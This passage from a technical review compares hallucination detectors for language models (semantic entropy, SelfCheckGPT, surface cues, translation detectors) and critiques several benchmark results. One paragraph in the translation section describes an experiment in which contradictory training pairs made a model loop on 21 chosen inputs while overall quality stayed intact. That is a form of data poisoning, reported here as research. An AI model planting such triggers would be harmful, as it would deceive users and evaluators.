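A low token probability can reflect doubt about a fact or just a choice between several good phrasings. Suppose a user asks how long the Velm Bridge is, and the model has four possible answers, each with a probability of 0.25. The answers might all give the same length ("412 metres", "412 m", "It is 412 metres long" and "The bridge measures 412 metres") or different lengths ("412 metres", "421 metres", "400 metres" and "390 metres"). The entropy over the four answers is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, in both cases, but only the second case shows doubt about the length.

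Claim-conditioned probability is meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at each word. A more direct approach is to have the model answer the same question several times and compare the answers' meanings.

### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

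The method samples several answers to a question, typically ten. An NLI model compares the answers, and two go in the same group if each entails the other. For example, "It is 412 metres long" and "The bridge measures 412 metres" go in the same group. "It is 412 metres long and opened in 1931" entails both, but neither entails the opening year, so it starts a new group.

If $N$ is the number of answers and $n_C$ the number in group $C$, the semantic entropy is

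$$\text{SE} = -\sum_C \frac{n_C}{N} \ln \frac{n_C}{N}$$

Suppose six of ten answers give 412 metres, three give 421 and one gives 400. The entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or 0.90. Ten answers with ten different lengths would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30, and ten identical answers would give 0. This discrete version only counts the answers in each group. If the model returns token probabilities, a detector can weight each group by the probabilities of its answers instead.

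The highest possible entropy depends on the number of answers, so scores from five and ten samples aren't directly comparable. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence score between 0 and 1. The 6/3/1 split then scores 0.61.

Semantic entropy applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so a user who received "412 metres" and one who received "400 metres" would see the same 0.90. The score also depends on how the NLI model groups the answers. If it grouped 412 with 421, the split would become 9/1 and the entropy would fall to 0.33.

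Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. They then measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. For claim D, a question might be "Which other building in the town did Ingrid Moe design?"

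The main test of semantic entropy covered 30 combinations of models and question-answering datasets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models answered without supporting passages, so the test measured how well each method detected incorrect answers, not unsupported ones.

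Bouchard and Chauhan tested such scores by sampling 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, using GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On open questions from Google searches, Gemini was right 28% of the time overall and 63% of the time when the answer's confidence passed a threshold of 0.6 on the best agreement score. More than a third of the answers that passed were still wrong.

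### SelfCheckGPT: other answers as evidence

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence of an answer against the model's other answers instead of against evidence. These answers should mostly agree on facts the model has learned and often differ on ones it made up.

One version of SelfCheckGPT uses an NLI model, with another sampled answer as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. It drops the neutral label and averages what remains over $N$ samples:

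$$\text{Score}(r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{P(C \mid S_n, r)}{P(E \mid S_n, r) + P(C \mid S_n, r)}$$

Here $r$ is the sentence, $S_n$ is one of the other answers, and $E$ and $C$ stand for entailment and contradiction. Suppose three of four other answers give the bridge's length as 412 metres and the fourth repeats claim C's 421. If the NLI model gives contradiction and entailment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02 for each of the three, and 0.01 and 0.97 for the fourth, claim C scores 0.74.

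Dropping the neutral label makes the score erratic when the other answers don't mention the claim. Claim D, with the invented probabilities used earlier (0.04 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.06 for contradiction), scores 0.60 in a comparison. Claim E, with 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, scores 0.40. The NLI model assigns neutral a probability of at least 0.90 for both pairs, yet the scores suggest moderate disagreement and differ by 0.20.

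Other versions of SelfCheckGPT compare word embeddings, count shared word sequences, or ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues tested them on 238 biographies that GPT-3 had written, again without a passage to follow, using 20 additional samples for each. People labelled the 1,908 sentences and found at least a minor inaccuracy in 73% of them. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision as a detector works down its ranking. A detector that ranks sentences at random would score about 0.73, the share of inaccurate sentences. The NLI version scored 0.925 and the version that prompts a language model 0.934, while using the least probable token in each sentence scored 0.875. Much of each score therefore comes from GPT-3's high error rate.

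### Errors that stay the same

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone asks the same question again. If a model hasn't learned the length of a bridge, it may answer 390 metres once and 450 the next time, and the disagreement shows that the answers are guesses.

A high-certainty error has no such variation. If all ten answers give the bridge's length as 421 metres, the semantic entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$, just as it would be for ten correct answers. SelfCheckGPT's score is also close to 0 because every sample entails the wrong sentence. Taking more samples barely helps, because it only makes the estimate of a low value more precise. If the model gives the wrong length with probability 0.98, the entropy approaches 0.10 as the number of samples grows.

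Such errors can occur even when a model has the right answer available, so false information in the training data doesn't explain all of them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, made small changes to the prompt that shouldn't have affected the answer, and collected the errors that followed. The model gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty by every measure they used, including token probability and semantic entropy.

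*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) cites this work as evidence of errors that no confidence-based detector can catch. That is true of detectors that repeat a single prompt, but the model answered the same questions correctly under another prompt, so comparing answers across prompts could expose some of these errors.

### Agreement without support

Repeated answers can also agree on something that the evidence doesn't contain. Suppose the model has the Velm Bridge passage and answers four more times:

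| Claim | Status | Content of the four other answers | SelfCheckGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened in 1931 | Supported | All give 1931 | Near 0 |
| B: shut for repairs in 1979 | Supported | All say it was closed from 1978 to 1980 | Near 0 if the NLI model understands the range |
| C: 421 metres long | Contradicted | Three give 412 metres, one gives 421 | 0.74 |
| D: Moe designed the town hall | Baseless | All mention the town hall | Near 0 |
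| E: country's finest bridge | Baseless | All praise it in similar terms | Near 0 |

The method catches C, which was a slip in sampling. It misses D because the model learned about the town hall in training and adds it every time, and E because the model routinely adds praise of this kind. Agreement shows that the model tends to repeat a claim, which can result from its training as easily as from the passage. This probably also explains why low perplexity favoured unsupported answers when a search returned only one passage.

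Supported answers can also disagree. If a user asks for an interesting fact about the bridge, four answers might give its opening year, three might name its designer and three might mention its repairs. The passage supports all ten answers, but their semantic entropy is 1.09, higher than for the disputed length.

### Results on current benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested both methods in OpenHalDet, released in June 2026, with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models wrote new answers for all 17 datasets, with five extra samples per question, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers using the reference answers. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four models, with the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT.

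| Task | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, eight datasets | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Answers from supplied text (RAGTruth) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

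Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, matched or beat both methods on most tasks. SelfCheckGPT had a clear lead only on summaries. Semantic entropy scored far below its original average of 0.79, though using five samples instead of ten may explain some of the difference. Its score on RAGTruth also varied by model, from 0.51 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.61 with Qwen3-8B.

The figures may overstate how well the weaker detectors work. All of the more than 500 AUROC values in the main results are above 0.5, although detectors this close to guessing should sometimes fall below it. Li and colleagues may have reversed some scores to get the better result, which a user without labelled examples couldn't do. With the Qwen models, perplexity and another entropy score also match to two decimal places in five cases, which suggests copying errors.

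Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, allow scores to fall below 0.5. Their study, from May 2026, compares 46 uncertainty scores on three older models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. RAGTruth is the only one of its four tasks with human labels and supplied evidence. The others ask for short facts, long factual articles, and information about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. The table gives the average AUROC for a few of the scores:

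| Score | RAGTruth | Short facts | Long articles | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

LUQ applies nearly the same NLI formula as SelfCheckGPT to every pair of sampled answers. LUQ worked well on short facts and had one of the highest scores on long articles, but it was worse than guessing on RAGTruth. With Mistral-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on short facts and 0.32 on RAGTruth. Unsupported answers from that model therefore tended to have lower entropy than supported ones on RAGTruth, so trusting low entropy in a retrieval system would have favored the unsupported answers.

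This result agrees with the bridge example, where the model repeats baseless claims, but it has other possible explanations. RAGTruth's human labels apply to fixed answers from the original dataset, while the scores come from ten newly sampled answers to the same prompt, so the scores can't detect a slip made only in the labelled answer. Pooling RAGTruth's three tasks may also have contributed to the reversal, as it may have for token entropy in the HALT experiments.

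Answer length also complicates the results. On RAGTruth, the share of Llama-2-13B answers with an error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, because a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. Counting tokens therefore gave an average AUROC of 0.69, higher than almost any uncertainty score. The probability of the whole answer also predicts errors partly because it falls with length. When Agnimo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, that probability remained useful for Mistral-7B, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but not for either Llama model.

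RAGTruth's labels also distinguish contradictions from baseless additions. The 46 scores ranked in much the same order for both types, so none stood out as especially suited to detecting one of them. Detection was best for answers that contained both.

The best score for one task was a poor guide to the best score for another. Agnimo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 across tasks for the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 across models for the same task.

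Mittal and Mittal, in an audit of detectors on small models, make a stronger claim about changing models. They tested four detectors on two models with 3 billion parameters, compressed to run on consumer hardware. Each model answered 200 trivia questions without evidence:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap among answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.72 | 0.86 |
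| Token margin | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy was the worst detector for Llama and the best for Qwen, but Mittal and Mittal have only thin evidence for their conclusion that the ranking of detectors inverts between models. Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so moving one of Qwen's correct answers from one end of a detector's ranking of answers to the other would change that detector's AUROC by 0.20. The rank correlation of −0.80 between the models covers only four detectors, and two random orderings of four items have a correlation that low or lower one time in six. The results do support Mittal and Mittal's advice to test a detector on the model it will be used with.

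In the audit, word overlap did about as well as the methods that use an NLI model. The paper says in places that this baseline needs no sampling, but it also describes the baseline as comparing the main answer with five sampled ones. Word overlap therefore avoids running the NLI model but still requires the extra answers. It may also do less well on longer answers, where a paraphrase changes more words.

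The audit also shows how faulty labels can make a working detector appear ineffective. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. The labelling program compared the words in the models' answers with those in reference answers and rated about 60% of the models' answers correct. Mittal and Mittal would expect about half that accuracy from models of this size.

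### Combining 31 signals

If no single score works everywhere, a classifier might learn when to rely on each one. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combines 31 features from up to 30 model calls per question, including semantic entropy, the spread of the answers' embeddings, and the similarity between a direct answer and one with step-by-step reasoning. A classifier built from decision trees and trained on Mistral-7B's answers to questions from seven datasets had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.58 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT.

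The result looks much weaker for each dataset separately:

| Dataset | Material | Share of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 41% | 0.75 |
| PopQA | Facts about famous and obscure subjects | 72% | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 30% | 0.65 |
| MuSiQue | Questions that need several facts | 85% | 0.65 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 81% | 0.58 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Includes unanswerable questions | 85% | 0.56 |
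| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 27% | 0.54 |

No dataset reaches the combined figure of 0.81. The classifiers for single datasets had fewer training examples, which explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the large differences in error rates. Ranking every question by the error rate of its dataset, without using the answer at all, would give an AUROC of about 0.78. Bera and colleagues standardised the features within each dataset, which makes the datasets harder to tell apart, but a classifier may still recognise yes/no questions because their answers can form only a few different patterns. (The 0.78 uses the listed dataset sizes, which add up to 6,017 examples, although the paper gives a total of 7,617.)

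The comparison with single scores is also uneven because BEACON learned from labelled examples, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT used none. One of BEACON's features, cluster entropy, had an AUROC of 0.28 on its own, which rises to 0.72 if high values are read as a sign of lower risk. Bera and colleagues treat it as a failed baseline, yet it is their classifier's most important feature. Learning to reverse this one score could account for more than half of the reported gain over semantic entropy.

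The labels add further doubt because an answer counted as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with a reference answer. Marín's example of Sydney and Canberra suggests that a wrong answer's embedding can be close to the right one's.

BEACON's weak results on yes/no and unanswerable questions are easier to interpret. A yes/no question allows only two meanings, so a model that guesses has a good chance of repeating the same answer. Bera and colleagues report that on SQuAD 2.0, Mistral-7B consistently made up answers to questions it should have declined and showed no uncertainty, so there was no disagreement to detect. The same situation arises in a retrieval system whenever its search misses the relevant passage.

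### The cost of asking again

Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing them takes more. Testing every pair of answers in both directions takes 20 NLI runs for five answers, 90 for ten and 380 for twenty. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group reduces the number of runs. SelfCheckGPT takes one run per sentence for each sample, or 200 runs for a ten-sentence answer with 20 samples.

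The benefit of extra samples grows much more slowly than their number. Suppose half of a model's possible answers contradict a claim. The standard error of the measured share is 0.22 with five samples, 0.16 with ten and 0.11 with twenty. Each doubling takes twice as many extra samples as the last and reduces the error by less. Manakul and colleagues also found that SelfCheckGPT's performance improved by less and less as they added samples.

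*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no benefit from sampling more than three answers. Its classifier uses NLI scores between the answers and between each answer and the question. Across 14 test sets, using ten samples instead of three changed the AUROC by at most 0.02. The paper also reports more than 90% average confidence, but this is the share of a question's sampled answers for which the classifier gave the majority verdict, so it measures agreement rather than accuracy. On one set of Mistral-7B answers, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.55.

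BEACON's results also vary little with the number of calls. Its AUROC was 0.79 with 30 calls, 0.77 with ten, and 0.78 with five calls and four features, so the differences are probably noise. Predicting errors from each dataset's error rate alone would give about 0.78, so the experiment can't show how many calls detection needs.

Comparing samples in a simpler way can save money without reducing the number of samples. For Llama-3.2-3B in OpenHalDet, word overlap between samples had an overall AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is cheaper still, but scored only 0.58. Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated answers were more competitive for reasoning and code than for question answering, where cheaper scores often did just as well.

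A detector can also rephrase the question instead of repeating one prompt ten times. For example, it can prompt the model with "How long is the Velm Bridge?" and "What is the Velm Bridge's length in metres?" and compare the two answers. BEACON includes such a test, called paraphrase stability. The model rewrites the question once and answers the new version, and the program measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers. This takes two model calls beyond the original answer.

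Rephrasing the prompt could reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, uncertainty-based detectors gave their lowest average scores to errors that some rephrasing corrected. A second wording would also expose some of the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues produced by changing the prompt.

There is little direct evidence that this works, however. Paraphrase stability ranks eleventh among BEACON's features, with 2.6% of the total importance, and Bera and colleagues don't report its AUROC alone or the effect of removing it. They suggest using three to five rephrasings and computing semantic entropy over all the answers, but haven't tested this. Rephrasing can also change the question's meaning. If the model turns the question about the bridge's length into one about its longest span, the two answers should differ, and the detector will wrongly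 treat that difference as a sign of uncertainty.

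## Signs in the wording itself: repetition, length, numbers and confident phrasing

A program can compute linguistic anomaly cues, such as repetition and unusual length, from the wording of a single answer. Some of the most detailed early tests come from machine translation, where researchers measured which kinds of error each cue catches.

### Looping and detached translations

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) describes two kinds of hallucinated translation. A detached translation is fluent but unrelated to the source sentence. An oscillatory translation repeats the same words or phrases. In one example, a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas became a rambling sentence about the United States that uses the phrase "has been in the" three times.

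An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words, so "has been in the" is a 4-gram. The program of Raunak and colleagues finds the highest count of any 4-gram in the translation and in the source, and flags the translation if

$$c_{\max}(\text{translation}) - c_{\max}(\text{source}) \geq 2$$

The pizza example gives $3 - 1 = 2$, so the program flags it. Subtracting the source's count keeps the program from flagging translations of texts that repeat themselves on purpose. For example, one German line in the training data is an eating noise written four times, and its correct translation is "gobble" written four times.

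In a retrieval system, the rule can use the retrieved passage as the source. Suppose a model answers, "The bridge opened in 1931, and the bridge opened in 1931, and the bridge opened in 1931." The 4-gram "the bridge opened in" occurs three times, while no 4-gram occurs more than once in the Velm Bridge passage. The rule therefore flags the answer, even though the passage supports its claim.

The rule also misses short loops. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Its most frequent 4-gram occurs twice, only one more time than the source's most frequent 4-gram. A stricter rule in *SALTED* (2022), a set of detectors for translation errors, would miss all of these examples because it requires the most frequent pair of words to occur more than ten times and to exceed the source's count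 by four.

Raunak and colleagues kept a flagged translation only if its embedding was also among the 1% least similar to the source. Of the 449 sentences that the repetition rule selected across ten datasets, only 6 met this second condition, possibly because a loop can repeat words that belong to the topic, as the aporia example does.

Contradictory training examples for particular inputs can make a model loop on those inputs, even if it otherwise works normally. One experiment added 21,000 wrong pairs to a training set of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. In the wrong pairs, each of 21 German sentences appeared a thousand times, each time with a different unrelated translation. The model trained on this data looped on 16 of those 21 sentences, while a model trained without the wrong pairs looped on none. Quality on the ordinary test set barely changed.

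Guerreiro and colleagues tested the repetition rule on 3,415 translations that professional translators had labelled. To collect them, they ran a German-English model on 1.3 million sentences and used several detectors to select translations that were likely to be bad. They also tested a rule that flags a translation if the model gives it for several different source sentences.

| Type of translation | Number in the dataset | Flagged for repeated 4-grams | Flagged as the same output for different sources |
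|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 86 | 32 | 2 |
| Strongly but not fully detached | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Fully detached | 118 | 0 | 7 |
| Less severe error | 1,073 | 0 | 19 |
| Correct | 2,048 | 0 | 18 |

Counting 4-grams caused no false alarms, but it found only 37% of the loops and none of the detached translations. The other rule flagged 47 translations, but only 10 were hallucinations. The best detector that didn't need a reference translation was the average log-probability per token, which ranks translations in the same order as perplexity.

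COMET-QE, a neural network that estimates translation quality without a reference, detected repetitive loops well but missed almost all the translations that were fully detached from their source. One of these turned a sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view into a remark about friendly hotel staff. The translation is fluent, so the error can't be detected from its wording alone.

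In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested more methods on the same collection. The first AUROC column covers every hallucination, including loops.

| Method | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.830 | 0.935 | 14% |
| Share of the output that depends on the source, from model internals | 0.849 | 0.987 | 13% |
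| Embedding similarity of source and translation (LaBSE) | 0.917 | 0.985 | 26% |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.909 | 0.987 | 24% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 0.661 | 14% |

Dale and colleagues found that fully detached translations were easier to detect than loops or strongly detached translations. The two best methods overall compare the translation with its source. Even so, at 90% recall, about three quarters of their flags were false, in a collection where hallucinations were far more common than in ordinary output. A second embedding model, LASER, scored only 0.794 for all hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues had used an earlier version of LASER for their 1% test, so a weak embedding model may also help explain why the test missed the loops.

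These results are mainly of historical interest. They come from one small German-English model, and Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test newer systems built on pretrained language models. Their definition of hallucination also excludes mistranslated names and dates, because such errors show an attempt to translate the source. Claim C, which gives the bridge's length as 421 metres instead of 412, would therefore count as an ordinary error. Claims D and E are more like detached output, but they are still about the bridge and its designer, which makes them harder to detect than a remark about hotel staff.

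### Six cues in a GraphRAG detector

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (December 2025) describes a detector for GraphRAG that combines surface cues with measurements from inside the model. In GraphRAG, the retrieved evidence is a list of facts from a database instead of a passage. Each fact has three parts, such as a film, the relation "release year" and 2001. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about films from 20 such facts, which always included those needed for the answer.

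The detector has two internal features. The first uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier tokens as it writes the next one. It compares the model's attention to the facts linking the question to the answer with its attention to everything else. The second measures how closely the model's internal representation of each answer token matches the most similar fact.

The paper then adds what it counts as six surface cues:

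- the length of the output;
- a repetition ratio;
- the average word length;
- the unique-word ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words;
- whether the answer begins with "ans:", as the instructions require;
- the numbers of commas and question marks.

XGBoost combines the features by building a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might flag a long answer only if it also contains many commas, a rule that a simple weighted sum can't express.

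| Features | AUROC, Llama-2-7B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| Internal similarity only | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Both internal features | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Both internal features and the surface cues | 0.833 | 0.851 |

The cues raised AUROC by about 0.18 for both models, slightly more than the two internal features together had raised it above chance. The paper nevertheless describes the internal features as the detector's foundation and the cues as a refinement, and its main comparison names the full detector after the internal features alone. Without the cues, the Llama version would have scored below one of the paper's own baselines, which measures the distance between question and answer embeddings and had an AUROC of 0.691.

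The experiment didn't test the cues alone, so it doesn't show how close to 0.833 they could get by themselves. With Llama, recall fell from 74% to 52% when the researchers added the cues. The full detector's flags were right 56% of the time for Llama and 40% for Qwen.

The labels give a reason to doubt that the cues detect missing support. A program compared each answer with the correct one and labelled it a hallucination if the two didn't match exactly and their word-overlap F1 was below 0.3. If the correct answer has $g$ words and the model's answer has $n$ words that include all of them, then

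$$F_1 = \frac{2g}{n+g}$$

Suppose the correct answer is a two-word name, and the model's answer contains that name but has 12 words after the program removes articles and punctuation. Its F1 is 4/14, or 0.29, so the program labels it a hallucination. Length therefore affects the label directly, and a classifier that uses length can learn this part of the labelling rule. Elsewhere, the paper describes the detector's training labels as exact matches, which would penalise extra words even more.

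The internal features have a different problem because, as the paper describes them, they depend on the correct answer, which a user checking a model's answer doesn't have. The program finds the relevant facts by tracing the shortest path from the question to that correct answer. The surface cues require only the text that the model wrote.

### Word pairs and fluency errors

In *Beyond ROUGE*, Li and Papalexakis (2025) try to use the whole pattern of word pairs in a text, whereas a simple repetition count uses only the most frequent n-gram. Their program builds a matrix with a row and a column for each distinct word. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of times word $j$ directly follows word $i$. It then computes the matrix's singular values, a list of numbers that summarises its structure, and passes them to a small neural network.

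For "the bridge the bridge the bridge", "bridge" follows "the" three times and "the" follows "bridge" twice:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 2. "The bridge opened in 1931" has five different words and four pairs that each occur once, so its singular values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. In any short text without repeated words, the number of ones is the number of words minus one, so the features encode length as well as repetition.

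Li and Papalexakis tested the method on three parts of HaluEval. They report an AUROC of up to 0.98 when the program builds each matrix from 20 texts that are either all hallucinated or all sound. The classifier then judges the whole batch, but a user has no way to sort answers into such batches beforehand. For single texts, the AUROC was 0.68 for dialogue and 0.54 for both general questions and summaries.

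Length could explain much of the better result for dialogue. Hallucinated dialogue responses averaged 13.9 n-grams, compared with 8.6 for sound ones. For answers to the general questions, the averages were almost the same, at 64.8 and 65.1. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.82 on batches of 20 general answers, so it also found some other regularity in the wording.

The researchers left out HaluEval's question-answering part because its correct answers are consistently shorter than the incorrect ones. To check the other parts for bias, they replaced the counts in the matrix with zeros and ones or with logarithms. The results were similar, so they concluded that bias has little influence. But neither change removes the effect of length, because a longer text still fills more of the matrix.

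SHROOM-CAP, a 2025 competition on language-model text about scientific publications, treats badly formed language as a problem in its own right. *Scalar_NITK at SHROOM-CAP* (R, 2025) describes fluency errors as grammatical mistakes, repetition and unnatural phrasing. Its system uses one model to detect these errors, combining statistical features of the text with embeddings, and a separate model that retrieves documents to check facts. This division is sensible because either problem can occur without the other, as in the looping answer about 1931, which has a fluency error but no unsupported claim, and D, which is in good English but unsupported.

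### Precise numbers, confident phrasing and self-contradiction

The table applies several cues to the five claims about the Velm Bridge:

| Claim | Status | Words | Unique-word ratio | Average word length | Numbers | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge opened in 1931. | Supported | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 | none |
| B: It was shut for repairs in 1979. | Supported | 7 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 | none |
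| C: It is 421 metres long. | Contradicted | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | none |
| D: Moe also designed the town hall. | Baseless | 6 | 1 | 4.3 | 0 | none |
| E: It is widely regarded as the country's finest bridge. | Baseless | 9 | 1 | 4.8 | 0 | "finest" |

Only E stands out, because it is the longest claim and the only one with a superlative. D looks like A and B. No method that uses wording alone can catch the error in C, because the correct sentence, "It is 412 metres long", has the same values in every column.

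#### Precise numbers

A program can measure precision by counting significant digits. "About 400 metres" has one, "412 metres" has three and "412.37 metres" has five. It can then treat a precise number as suspicious if the sentence doesn't name a source, for example with "according to". The novelty check instead looks for the number in the evidence.

A model can write exact figures both when it invents them and when it copies them correctly from a passage. Treating exact figures as a warning sign would therefore give C and its correct version the same score, and would miss D and E, which contain no numbers. It would also favour "about 400 metres" over "412 metres", although the passage says 412.

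The evidence for checking numbers is stronger than the evidence for distrusting them. Snel and Oh found that unsupported spans often begin with a name, number or other detail, so numbers are a good place to start checking. But their experiment didn't show that a number without a stated source is more likely to be unsupported than one with a source. In translation, *SALTED* flagged 405 outputs of a competition-winning system for errors in numerical values, compared with 108 for hallucinations. A translation should preserve the numbers in its source, so this result also supports checking numbers against a text.

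#### Overconfident phrasing

The simplest measure uses two lists, one of words that strengthen a statement, such as "certainly", "clearly" and "definitely", and one of words that weaken it, such as "perhaps", "may" and "about". The score is the number of strengthening words minus weakening words, divided by the length of the answer. A language model could rate the tone instead, which would handle phrases that no list contains.

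With these lists, "The bridge is certainly 412 metres long" scores 1/7, or 0.14, and "It may be about 421 metres long" scores −2/7, or −0.29. The program therefore rates the supported statement as more suspicious than the contradicted one. C and D contain no words from either list and score 0. E would also score 0 unless the list included superlatives. Its phrase "widely regarded" is hard to classify because it makes the praise sound established without saying whose opinion it is.

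Testing the common claim that language models sound surer when they are wrong requires comparing their wrong answers with their right ones. Examples of confident errors aren't enough. If a model uses confident language in 90% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, that language doesn't help identify errors, even though nearly all of them contain it.

Several results resemble this claim, but none is a primary source for it. Simhi and colleagues collected high-certainty errors, but they measured certainty through probabilities and repeated answers rather than tone, and their results don't show that wrong answers are more certain than right ones. Li and colleagues tested the confidence a model states in words when asked, which may differ from the tone it adopts on its own.

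Definitions may also contribute to the impression that hallucinations sound confident, because some exclude hesitant errors. Many of the papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed count only confident or plausible-sounding errors as hallucinations, and R likewise describes factual hallucinations as solid-sounding but false.

How a benchmark treats refusals can reverse the apparent link between tone and error. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, so answers such as "I'm not sure" would make weak wording look like a sign of error. A benchmark that leaves refusals out could show the opposite. A fair test would take one model's answers to the same kind of question, remove refusals, and compare the tone of right and wrong answers of similar length.

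#### Self-contradiction

An NLI model can find contradictions within an answer by comparing every sentence with every other. The answer's score is the highest contradiction probability among these comparisons. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, this method needs no extra samples.

This cue has a logical basis that tone and length lack. A consistent passage can't support two contradictory claims, so at least one of them must be unsupported. If the bridge answer gave "421 metres" in one sentence and "412 metres" in another, a detector could establish without access to the passage that there was an error, but not which figure was wrong.

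The five claims in the bridge answer are compatible with each other, so the cue misses C, D and E. It can also cause false alarms when an NLI model resolves a pronoun incorrectly or compares statements about different times. If each of the 20 comparisons among five sentences had an independent 1% chance of a false contradiction, an answer with no contradictions would have a $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%, chance of a false alarm.

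*Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* used contradictions within each text as part of a larger method, so its results don't measure how well self-contradiction works alone. The GraphRAG detector's results don't measure this either, because its surface cues don't include self-contradiction, precise numbers or confident phrasing.

### When length identifies the task

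The main objection to surface cues is that a detector using them may pick up on where an answer came from rather than whether it contains an error. Suppose one task has 100 long answers, 80 with an error, another has 100 short answers, 20 with an error, and length doesn't help find errors within either task. If a detector gives all the long answers one score and all the short answers a lower one, an answer with an error scores higher than a sound answer in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80, although the detector has only identified the task.

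Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found nearly this situation in RAGTruth, whose answers come from three tasks. In the test set, Llama-2-7B made errors in 35% of its answers to questions, 34% of its news summaries and 82% of its answers turning structured data into prose. The researchers wrote a rule that flags every data-to-prose answer and passes everything else. With equal numbers of each task, the rule catches 54% of the answers with errors and passes 88% of the sound ones, so its AUROC is $(0.54 + 0.88)/2 = 0.71$.

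ReDeEP, an advanced detector that uses the model's attention and internal representations, scored 0.73 on the same answers, or 0.75 in its other version. Within the separate tasks, the first version did much worse:

| Answers from Llama-2-7B | AUROC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|
| All three tasks together | 0.73 |
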